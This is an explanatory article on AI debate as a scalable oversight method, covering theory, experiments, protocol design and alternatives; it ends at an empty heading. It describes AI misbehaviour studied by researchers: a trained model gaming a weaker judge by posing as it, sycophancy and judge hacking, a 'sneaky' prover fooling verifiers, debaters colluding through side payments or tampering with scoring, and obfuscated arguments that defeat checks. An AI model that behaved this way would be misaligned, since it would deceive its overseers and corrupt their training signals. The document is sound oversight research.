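# AI systems that debate, judge and bargain with one another: debate as a method of oversight

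## Why AI systems would be set to debate and judge each other

Debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict sets each system's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scalable oversight methods as ways for less capable systems to oversee and control more capable ones, and names better debate protocols as one of the research frontiers.

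### Rewarding work that the judge cannot check

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the answer gets a score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For some tasks, the score can come from comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or running a program's tests. Much other work has no such check, so a person or another model has to judge the answer. Training on people's judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and training on a model's judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). RLAIF spares developers from writing a separate scoring rule for every task.

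Both procedures depend on a judge who can tell good work from bad. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot say what would make the report better, so the reader's score carries little information about its quality. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on failures such as deception, for which public benchmarks exist. They contrast these failures with hard-to-supervise tasks, where flawed human judgment lets an AI system's errors pass.

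The volume of AI output also makes human oversight harder. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026). They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Bodkin and colleagues think that volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. They also know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so debate is still a research proposal in late 2026.

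A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in a single decision, because training reinforces whatever the judge approves. If a trick reliably fools the judge, training makes it more common. Gaining reward by exploiting errors in the scoring, instead of doing the task well, is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case from Google DeepMind. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems and had a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge its solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The team used the correct answers (the ground truth) only for measurement, not for training.

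Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The trained model had started to insert commentary in which it posed as the judge. It did this in about 90 percent of cases three tenths of the way through training and in nearly all cases by six tenths. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer working on a task without known correct answers would have seen only the rising reward.

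The judge in that experiment was deliberately the weaker model. Kenton and colleagues consider it a natural path for AI development that each generation of models judges the next, in which case the judge will usually be weaker. Human judges have biases too. Their ratings in RLHF can favour sycophantic answers, which tell people what they want to hear, and even trained judges show anchoring and hindsight bias, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) recounts. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater exploits the biases or mistakes of a human or AI judge. A stronger AI overseer might make fewer mistakes, but someone would have to establish that it is trustworthy, and the Singapore Consensus calls the unverified alignment of overseer AIs a core research gap.

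### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues start by ordering tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate the easiest ones. For harder tasks, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good result. For still harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. An AI system could point out those flaws, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the criticism of that criticism. They proposed running this exchange as a game between two systems of roughly equal strength, until it reaches a point simple enough for the person to judge.

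In the basic version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Many later experiments use unequal roles, with a proposer who offers an answer and a critic who examines or attacks it.

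This is a constant-sum game, meaning that the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, the proposer's reward was its share of the judge's votes and the critic's reward was the remaining share, so six votes out of eight gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The 2018 proposal uses a zero-sum game, in which the rewards add up to zero, but this difference doesn't change how the players should play.

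The proposal illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because changing the argument counts as admitting defeat.

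The full case for an answer is a tree of every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply, and it is far too large for a person to read. A debate is short because it follows a single path through the tree. If both debaters choose their moves well, the path runs through the most contested points, and its outcome is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about the quality of the opening move. Complexity theory gives a formal version of this argument for idealised players and judges.

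Debate as a method of oversight then depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep every supporting statement consistent with the facts and with the other statements, while the opponent needs to refute only one of them. Irving and colleagues tested this informally with people. Two human debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog, described it to a judge who could not see it, and could each reveal one pixel. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye, for example, the liar has to call it a blade of grass and then explain why there is no green above or below it. The honest player usually won. Irving and colleagues call the claim empirical, meaning that it may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

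If any lie loses to a competent reply, proponents of debate expect honesty at equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. A debater that lies would do better by telling the truth, so a pair of strategies that includes lying cannot be an equilibrium. Proponents also hope that training finds such an equilibrium and that a debater close to it, though short of perfect play, is still mostly honest, but neither follows from the claim about lies.

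### The image experiment

The language models of 2018 were too weak to argue in words, so the first test used pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The judge was a small image classifier that never saw a whole digit. Irving and colleagues trained it beforehand to identify a digit from six pixels, or four in a second version, picked at random from the inked part of the image.

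The debaters saw the full image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels of their choice, which they could not misreport. The judge then decided which of the two claimed digits better fitted the revealed pixels. In the main version, both debaters declared their digit before the first move. In a harder version, the liar did not declare a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

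| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins, no declaration | Honest player's wins, digits declared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The gain is large, even though the test was hard on the honest player. For each image, the liar tried all nine false digits and was counted as the winner if any of them succeeded. The liar won far more often when it did not have to declare a digit in advance and could adapt its story as pixels appeared. The honest player also did better moving second. With six pixels and declared digits, it won 90.4 percent of the time when moving second and 87.4 percent when moving first.

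The lies that did succeed were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A dishonest debater could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only inked pixels. An honest debater could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

The experiment is weak evidence about AI systems that argue in language. Its debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. This approximates ideal play but leaves open whether training would produce it. The debaters also had more information than the judge, which is easier to arrange than better reasoning, and they argued by revealing pixels, which cannot be false in the way a sentence can. The comparison did not include a single player choosing pixels with no opponent, so the figures do not isolate the opponent's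 effect. OpenAI's own announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), called the experiments "quite preliminary" and added that humans might turn out to be poor judges.

### Training, single decisions and votes

The 2018 proposal uses debate to train models. The debaters play many debates, and training adjusts them according to the verdicts, in the hope of producing a model that gives honest answers. After training, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without a debate, so the method should be judged by whether those answers have improved.

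Debate can also help someone make a single decision, without changing the debaters. The person reads two opposing cases on a question and decides between them, and the aim is a correct verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studies this use of debate. It accounts for what the judges believed beforehand, to separate the effect of the arguments from what the judges already knew.

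Such studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before the judge. In the version that *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes, the consultant has an even chance of arguing for the right answer or the wrong one, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, where a model presents its work and no one argues against it. In the 2026 study with human judges, debate made the judges more accurate than they were beforehand, but consultancy did not.

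Some uses fall between the two. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested, without training the debaters, whether debate gives better reward labels, which a developer could use to train a model. Debate improved the labels only when the critic was better at telling correct from incorrect answers than the judge was when reading the answer alone.

Debate can work for training a model but not for making a single decision, or the reverse. Kenton and colleagues describe work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made the proposer's solutions more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A developer who wanted only better solutions might accept that result, but it should not satisfy someone relying on the critic to decide whether a particular solution is correct. Julian Michael makes a related complaint that experiments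 up to the time of the talk had mostly shown supervisors reaching more accurate verdicts, when the goal is to train models that are themselves more truthful.

A third practice, which computer scientists call multi-agent debate, has little in common with the others beyond the name. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then vote. There is no judge, and no model gains from another's error. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much the discussion contributes. Five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B that voted without discussion averaged 76.9 percent across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 percent for the best discussion format and 72.1 percent for a single copy.

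They also offer a mathematical reason why discussion moves individual beliefs up or down but, on average, brings them no closer to the truth. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a weight of 6 out of 10, then reads answers from five peers, each right with probability 0.6. If it adds one unit of weight for each answer, the correct answer gains three units on average, which brings it to 9 out of 15, still 0.6. The argument assumes that models count their peers' answers without testing them, so it doesn't settle what happens when a critic is rewarded for finding the flaw in an answer and showing it to a judge.

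### When debaters have something to trade

Debate can fail if this reward no longer sets the debaters against each other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but concluded that this would make matters worse. Nobody has an independent definition of honesty on which to base the reward, so two debaters could earn it by telling lies that agree. The researchers also imagine a debater that breaks into the software running the debate and changes the scoring so that both sides always win. In both cases the total payoff is no longer fixed, and a critic can profit by keeping quiet about a flaw.

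Cooperation of this kind, which defeats the purpose of the arrangement the AI systems work in, is called collusion. Constant-sum rewards remove only the motive that comes from the rewards themselves. Any share of the verdict that a critic gives up goes to the proposer, and handing part of it back cannot leave both ahead. But debaters may also care about things other than the verdict. For example, a proposer might control computing time that the critic needs for another task. If the proposer transfers some of it in return for the critic letting a flawed answer through, they may both come out ahead, and the judge reads an exchange in which nobody raised a serious objection. The computing time is a side payment, something of value that one player gives another outside the rewards set by the game, and the debaters can bargain over its size. Whether such a deal is possible depends on what each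 debater values, what it can transfer and whether it can count on the other to deliver, and a judge who sees only the arguments learns none of this.

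## Setting the rules and the rewards of a debate

Whether two debaters have opposed interests depends first on the rules of the debate. Even a very short debate needs rules for who picks the answers, who speaks when, what the judge reads and how the verdict determines the rewards.

### One debate from answer to reward

In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues used one model as both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. The proposer reasons in private and then writes a visible solution, explaining that fifty of the numbers are divisible by 2 and twenty by 5, but ten are divisible by both and would be counted twice, so the answer is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. The critic sees the question and the solution, but not the private reasoning, and writes a short critique. Since the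 solution is correct, the critic can find little to fault. It might wrongly object that the question says "or", so nothing should be subtracted.

The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the proposer wins. It should go by the final answer and ignore the quality of the reasoning. The judge votes eight times, and the votes can differ because a language model's output varies from run to run. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. In a longer version, the proposer writes a rebuttal before the vote, and the rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution.

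Now suppose the proposer forgot the overlap and answered 70. The critic could point out that the solution counts 10 twice, as a multiple of 2 and as a multiple of 5. If this persuades the judge in seven votes out of eight, the proposer gets 0.125 and the critic 0.875. But the reward depends only on the votes, so if six of them still went to 70, the proposer would get 0.75 for a wrong answer, the same as it did for the right one.

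Kenton and colleagues also deducted reward for critiques that were too long and gave −1 to a player whose output broke the required format. The two players' rewards then no longer add up to 1, but a penalty for one player does not raise the other's reward.

### Who chooses the answers

| Format | Who chooses the answer to defend | Who argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned debate | The experimenter, who gives each debater one of two answers | The other debater |
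| Open debate | One of the debaters | The other debater, who has to take the remaining answer |
| Proposer-critic debate | The proposer, who writes its own answer | A critic, who in some versions may agree |
| Assigned consultancy | The experimenter, who assigns the wrong answer half the time | Nobody |
| Open consultancy | The consultant | Nobody |

Experimenters have usually assigned the sides. They take a multiple-choice question, keep the correct answer and one wrong answer, and tell each debater which to defend. One debater therefore always defends the correct answer, and the experimenter can measure how much easier that answer is to argue for. However, a debater told to defend the wrong answer may believe that answer is right. The debater is then not lying, so the debate does not test whether lies are hard to defend.

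In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side four models consistently took on 145 moral and opinion questions, then had the models argue both sides. All four were more persuasive when arguing for the side they had already taken. The questions have no agreed answers, so the result cannot show whether the judge got closer to the truth.

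Letting debaters choose their side is closer to how a developer would use debate in training, but a debater may choose the side the judge wants to hear. When Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone who disagreed with the model, the model often switched to the judge's side, which it rarely did without the description. Training could teach debaters to do this even without a description, since they would learn which answers win.

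The rules also have to specify whether the judge compares two answers or examines one. Comparing two is easier, especially if the judge knows that one of them is correct. Experiments that use multiple-choice questions guarantee a correct answer among the options, but someone asking a real question has no such guarantee. A long report or a computer program also has no single obvious rival. A proposer and a critic suit this kind of work better, because the critic can point out a flaw without producing a whole alternative.

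A critic who must always object will sometimes object to correct work. Elasky and colleagues therefore let the critic agree or disagree with the proposer, and both could win or lose. This is harmless when nobody trains the debaters on the result. Training on it would reward both debaters for a shared mistake that the judge accepts, which is the danger Irving and colleagues saw in rewarding both. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but they kept the constant-sum reward. Following this prompt would help the proposer win votes and so lower the critic's own reward.

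### Turns, rebuttals and questions

In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round's argument without seeing the other's. In a sequential debate, the second speaker can read and answer the first speaker's latest argument, but nobody can answer the second speaker's final argument. Simultaneous turns are fairer, but debaters have to wait until the next round to respond to each other. A critic has to read the solution before criticising it, so a proposer-critic debate always begins sequentially. Elasky and colleagues made the later speeches simultaneous.

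The evidence on whether speaking order matters is mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy between the two kinds of turns. Carro and colleagues found that the second speaker won far more often than chance in five of six pairings of models. These results are compatible. If the correct side speaks second in half the debates, favouring the second speaker will cause mistakes in some debates and prevent them in others, so the bias may not show in the judge's average accuracy. The bias may also be stronger on moral questions, where the judge has less to check.

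Even in a simultaneous debate, one argument has to appear first on the page. Carro and colleagues had the judge read each simultaneous debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped the second time. They could not do this with sequential debates, because swapping would put a reply before the argument it answered.

More rebuttals give an honest debater more chances to expose a flaw, but they lengthen the transcript and take more computing time. In the 2024 study, cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy, and Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals when the aim was a single verdict. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, found no effect on school mathematics problems either. They note that under the original theory, extra turns should help only on harder problems, so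 the problems in these studies may have been too easy to show a benefit.

The judge's access to information affects what a debate experiment measures. In some tasks in the 2024 study, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and they quoted passages that a tool confirmed were genuine. Debate in these tasks helps partly by giving the judge information. In other tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and differed from them only in ability, which is closer to the problem of supervising a more capable system. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues created a third kind of gap between debaters and judge by giving only the debaters a calculator.

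Letting the judge ask about whatever seems unclear has not helped so far. The 2024 study left questions out of its debates because an earlier experiment had found no improvement, and Elasky and colleagues dropped them after a preliminary test with the same result. Questions may do harm when there is no opponent. In the small test by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, honesty had less of an advantage when the judge could converse with a single consultant than when it read one argument or none. They suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. A person might ask better questions than their judge, the small model GPT-4o mini.

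### A fair comparison for debate

In assigned consultancy, a more persuasive consultant makes the judge less accurate if the judge cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Comparing debate with assigned consultancy is therefore a weak test of debate. According to Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, beating assigned consultancy amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

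Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed a fairer comparison. The consultant picks a side and argues for it, and its reward is the probability the judge then assigns to that side. After training, the user takes the side the consultant picks. If true answers are easier to argue for, even a consultant rewarded only for persuading the judge will learn to choose them.

Roger argues that this can even beat debate. Suppose a judge rates the case for the true answer at 60 out of 100 on average and the case for the false answer at 55, but individual ratings swing unpredictably by 30 points. A judge comparing two such cases will be right only slightly more than half the time. A consultant that cannot predict the swings does best by always choosing the true answer.

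A debate researcher who replied to Roger rejected the example's assumption that an argument is equally convincing whether or not an opponent answers it. An AI system can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge might accept either argument if shown only that one, but can compare them if shown both. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better for very capable systems.

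The assigned version makes it easier to measure what the judge learns from the exchange, and another researcher in the same discussion defended the even split on those grounds. In open consultancy, if a model picks the right answer 90 percent of the time, a judge can score 90 percent by always agreeing, without supervising anything. Open consultancy is fairer because the consultant does not have to argue against its own view, but its score partly reflects how honest current models already are.

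The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues compared the open formats. Its models chose the correct answer on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task. When the choice was wrong, judges noticed much more often in open debate than in open consultancy. When the choice was right, judges were somewhat less accurate in debate, because the opponent persuaded some of them to reject it. A developer worried about reinforcing errors might accept that loss of accuracy. But the study reused debates with assigned sides for this comparison and counted a side as chosen if it matched the model's answer to a direct question, so the choices could not reflect any attempt to please the judge.

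Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how much better an AI system scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the system argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when the system argues for that instead. The advantage of honesty is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives either answer a probability of 1 when the system argues for it, so the advantage is zero however honest the system is.

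### Alternatives to adversarial argument

Some researchers doubt that debaters should try to win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow from human mediation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two AI consultants answer a question independently, and the procedure starts if they disagree. In each turn, both look for the crux, the premise, step or sub-question on which the dispute depends. Each then updates its confidence, decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

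The test used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent sets of arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's own answer, no judge | 64.6% |

Standard debate did about as well as choosing at random between the two consultants' answers. Disagreement Resolution did better, but not quite as well as taking the stronger consultant's answer. A user may not know in advance which consultant is stronger. The gain over debate ranged from 4.3 percentage points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to 21.3 with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than Disagreement Resolution.

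The judge had little influence on these results. The consultants agreed in at least 96 percent of cases. When they agreed, the judge accepted their answer at least 99.5 percent of the time, including when that answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, but two consultants colluding to deceive the judge would present it with the same kind of consensus.

Prover-verifier games also have two opposing sides, but the judge never sees them together. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model at OpenAI to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier, and the "sneaky" prover earned it for incorrect solutions that did so. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the verifier to tell correct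 solutions from incorrect ones, including incorrect ones that had fooled earlier versions. This method requires known correct answers, which debate training is meant to do without.

The aim was to make solutions easy to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to check as before training and were correct more often. They were correct less often than those of the model trained only for accuracy, and the researchers call this gap a legibility tax. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. People seemed to find them harder to spot, though that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

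Market making replaces the verdict with a prediction. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a version in which one model predicts what a person will eventually think about a question, and another looks for an argument that would move the person as far as possible from that prediction. If the first model predicts a 70 percent chance that the person will say yes, the second earns reward for finding an argument that would lower the chance to 40 percent. The first model then predicts again after seeing the argument, and the two repeat this until the predictions stop changing. The developer keeps the predictor and discards the arguer. The name comes from prediction markets, where a stable price suggests that no further news would change it.

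In market making, the arguer must care only about its current step, or it could get more reward by releasing information in small pieces. Hubinger thinks this may be easier to verify than debate's requirement that a debater not plan beyond the current debate. Market making would also take in every persuasive argument, while a debate covers only the two strongest positions. But a person can stop changing their mind while still being wrong. Another objection is that market making can't handle questions as complicated as debate can. To settle a dispute over the sum of 1,024 numbers, debaters can repeatedly halve the list and follow the half they disagree about, reaching a single number in ten steps. A person who has to be convinced of the whole sum, and can't trust anyone's subtotals, needs about a thousand additions.

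Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version without training any models or involving a person. One copy of a model estimated the probability that a claim was true, and another copy argued for changing the estimate. They stopped when three successive estimates were within 0.2 of one another, or after ten estimates. Average accuracy changed by between −1 and +10 percentage points relative to the first estimate, depending on the model family and the test. Qwen3 8B gained at least 11 points on all five tests, while gpt-oss-20b lost accuracy on four. Because the first copy was revising its own estimate, the experiment mostly tests whether objections improve a model's estimates. It did not test arguers that set out to deceive.

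## Checking what the theory promises and assumes

The mathematical case for debate rests on the halving procedure, in which debaters narrow 1,024 numbers down to one in ten steps. The procedure lets a judge with little time rule on a question too large to check. It also demands a lot of the debaters, and most later work on the theory tries to reduce those demands.

### From 1,024 numbers to one

Suppose Alice claims that a list of 1,024 whole numbers adds up to 50,100, when the true total is 50,000, and Bob disputes her claim. The judge can look up any single number on the list but doesn't have time to add them all up. The rules require Alice to split the list in half and state a subtotal for each half, with the two subtotals adding up to her claimed total. Bob then picks one half to dispute, and Alice splits that half in the same way.

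| Split | Numbers in dispute | Alice's subtotals | True subtotals | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 25,100 and 25,000 | 25,000 and 25,000 | First half |
| 2 | 512 | 12,400 and 12,700 | 12,400 and 12,600 | Second half |
| 10 | 2 | 52 and 148 | 52 and 48 | Second number |

After ten splits, Alice is claiming that one number is 148, and the judge checks the list and finds 48. Splitting the total differently would not have helped Alice. Two true subtotals add up to the true total, so a false total always leaves at least one false subtotal for Bob to pick. Spreading the error by claiming 25,050 for each half would not help either, because the judge compares whole numbers exactly and would catch an error of 1 at the end as surely as an error of 100. If the total is true, Alice can give true subtotals at every split, and Bob's objection fails at the last number whichever halves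 Bob picks.

The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, and a list of a million numbers would need only 20 splits. Bob still has to add up the numbers to know which subtotal is false, so the procedure works only if the honest debater can do the computation that the judge can't.

### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about how hard a question debate can settle. They modelled the judge as a procedure that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Complexity theorists often use polynomial time as a stand-in for what is feasible. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play. Their theorem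 is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom debate gives the right answer, if both sides play optimally and make polynomially many statements.

The proof adds one statement at a time. A judge who answers alone can handle the problems in P, which are solvable in polynomial time. If Alice may offer a statement x in support of "yes", the judge can handle problems in NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. Now let Bob reply with a statement y, trying to make the judge say no. Alice wins only if there is an x that the judge accepts for every possible y. Each further pair of statements adds another "there is" (∃) and another "for every" (∀):

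∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here q is the question and H is the judge's verdict, where 1 means yes. A textbook result shows that any PSPACE question can be written in this form, with polynomially many alternations. The formula is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy, so under optimal play Alice wins if the answer is yes and Bob wins otherwise.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below a huge limit. If the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, Alice and Bob can halve the range a hundred times, and the judge then tests a single number for primality. But no computer could go through 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, so the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem's importance also depends on the unproven belief that PSPACE contains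 problems outside P. If it didn't, the theorem would still be true, but a polynomial-time judge would not need the debaters.

A 1992 theorem shows that a judge who asks random questions can check any PSPACE computation with a single prover. As Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*, the proof needs the whole computation in precise mathematical form, so it fails if some steps consult a black box, such as a person's judgment or the contents of the web. A debate between two provers still works in that case, because the last disputed step can be a question for a person.

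*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of a debate the judge has to read. It measures this by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must look up in the question and the transcript to reach the right verdict. The paper uses cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names one step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of s logic gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

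Alice can also write out the judge's own reasoning, so that the judge has to check only one step of it. This gives their main result, that the problems debate can settle with a number of look-ups proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a short hint allowed for each length of question. They conclude that an input of a million bits takes around 20 look-ups however complex the problem is. But 20 is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit. The upper limit depends on the size of the judge's circuit, and is about 43 for a circuit with n² gates. Both numbers are small, but they count bits and leave out the effort of judging a contested passage. This result, too, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

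### A flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limits that a dishonest opponent can exploit. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions in which people played the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument that the honest side knew was wrong but couldn't fault at any particular step. Barnes and Christiano called these "obfuscated arguments."

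Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, the step will be true 999 times out of 1,000, and the judge will see the objection fail. Repeatedly halving the argument to narrow the search doesn't help, because the debater would have to guess which half contains the flaw ten times in a row. Even checking 500 steps at random would find the flaw only half the time.

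The judge can't just side with the objector either. A dishonest critic can also insist that a correct 1,000-step argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and that debate looks almost the same as one where the argument really is flawed. If the judge trusts long arguments, liars will win nearly every time, but distrusting them means rejecting honest ones too.

An argument that can survive a few mistakes is much easier to check. If it took 100 false steps out of 1,000 to overturn the conclusion, 44 random checks would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust arguments that are either small enough to search or robust in this way, but that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

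Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but reliably picking the right one at every stage would amount to factoring the number. They doubt that this trick would work in a real debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof that the test is valid.

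The physics arguments had no such giveaway. A debater builds one by picking a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong, then arguing from that subclaim to the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything. Honest arguments could look just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano laid out two that had about 30 claims each before they were half finished, and the judge often needed to be 99 percent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. The judge of the 1,024 numbers could catch an error of 1, but people judging physics claims are rarely that precise.

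### Doubly-efficient debate

One reply is to stop halving and have Alice record every step as she carries out the task. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a game in which Bob reads this record and may challenge one step as faulty, which the judge then checks. Alice wins if the step is right; otherwise Bob wins. The debaters predict how people would answer each question of judgment in the task, and the judge can ask real people.

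The theorem covers any task that takes T steps. The honest debater wins with work roughly proportional to T log T, only slightly more than doing the task, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however large T is. The 1,000-step argument is no longer a problem, because a person could check any one of its steps, and Bob can check them all before the judge gets involved. The liar in the RSA-2048 example would have to write out a check for every possible factor, and there are far too many.

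This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question, but another version allows for disagreement. In an example from the paper, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out a study and states that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. Bob can accept this or stop the debate. If he stops it, the judge puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. If Bob never objects, Alice's final result stands. The debaters draw random numbers jointly, so neither can choose how the uncertain steps turn out.

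With these rules, a true claim wins at least three fifths of the time and a false one at most two fifths, and repeating the debate widens the gap. But the theorem assumes a limit on how errors add up. If the probabilities of people's answers shift by at most a small amount δ, the probability of the final result must shift by less than K times δ, for a known number K. Without this limit, 1,000 answers that were each off by 0.1 percentage points could together reverse the result.

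The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the task. Even so, with the constants in the published protocol, checking one disputed step takes about 20 million judgments when K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were not trying to make the constants small, and they used different ones when they formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean. The theorem describes how the number of judgments grows, but it is a poor guide to how many a debate would need.

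When Alice must also come up with the plan, the guarantees still hold if she adds a justification that people could check step by step. This requirement is the method's main restriction. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can often have good reason to be 90 percent confident without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify. The debaters must also predict human judgment accurately, and the theorems don't cover judges who make systematic errors.

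### Prover-estimator debate

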